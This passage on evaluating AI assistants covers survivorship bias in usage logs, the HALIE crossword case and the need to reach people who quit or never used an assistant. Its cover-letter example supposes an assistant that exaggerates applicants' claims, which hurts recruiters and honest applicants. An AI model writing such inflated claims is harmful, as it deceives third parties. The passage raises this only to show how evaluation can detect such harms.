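People who stop using an assistant no longer appear in its logs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 300 of the other 400 leave. The share of satisfied users in the next month's logs will rise from 60% to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind. Some of HALIE's crossword players stopped consulting the model after it gave wrong answers, and a count of their later requests would not show why.

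Developers can contact people who stop using an assistant. In an experiment, they can also follow everyone they assigned to a version, including those who gave up on it. Neither method reaches people who never tried the assistant, so developers would have to recruit them separately.

Some people are affected by the assistant's output without ever using it. Shen and colleagues include them among the humans with whom AI should be aligned. In the case of cover letters, these people include the recruiter who has to read 200 similar letters, and the applicant who wrote an honest letter without help and lost the job to someone whose assistant had exaggerated. Both could be worse off even if every user were satisfied. To detect these harms, a developer would have to interview recruiters, or compare what the letters claim with what the new employees can do.
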